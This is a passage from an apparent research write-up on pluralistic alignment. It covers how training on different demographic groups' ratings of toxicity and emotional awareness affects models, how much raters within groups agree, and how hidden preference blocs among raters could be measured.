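None of the group differences carried over to the other quality. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and models trained on different political or ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness showed no detectable difference in toxicity. A developer can't assume that a group with a distinct view of one quality has a distinct view of another.

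GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, and the team checked its scores against experts. The study therefore doesn't show that any group was better served by a model trained on its own feedback. Black participants might have found the model trained on Black raters' feedback more emotionally aware, even though GPT-4o-mini rated it less so. The comparisons also used one trait at a time, so they don't show how feedback from, say, conservative women would affect a model.

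### Where real minorities seem to fall

In the earlier two-by-two table, the best-documented minorities, including almost every demographic group in these studies, are those that developers can identify but whose members don't agree very much. Average ratings differ between groups, so multigroup guarantees have something to correct. Because agreement within groups mostly lies between 0.2 and 0.45, proportional axioms can help only on the prompts where enough members agree.

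Identifiable blocs appear to be rarer. Young Black raters in DIVE are the strongest candidates, but their agreement is partial and concerns harm, and it may involve too few people to meet the quota on a short slate.

A rater's individual identity predicts their ratings much better than their recorded traits do, so minorities that are both scattered and not revealed by those traits could be very common. But part of this advantage comes from personal habits in using a rating scale, and nobody has separated these habits from differences in what people want.

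These studies barely measure hidden blocs, because they sort people by traits before looking for agreement. The Remesh sessions provide weak evidence of such blocs, since the diverse approval score often left some cohesive group unrepresented. The satisfaction rates for simulated people on Remesh and Reddit don't measure hidden blocs either, because they are calculated by taking the simulated preferences as given.

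To measure hidden blocs, researchers would have to ask many people to approve or reject the same responses, find the responses with a quota of supporters, and only then test whether traits predict who those supporters are. They could already try this method on PluriHarms and the 350-conversation part of DICES, where every rater judged every item. That would identify people who object to the same things, but finding people who want the same response requires approval ballots on the prompts that a reward model will score, along with the voters' traits.
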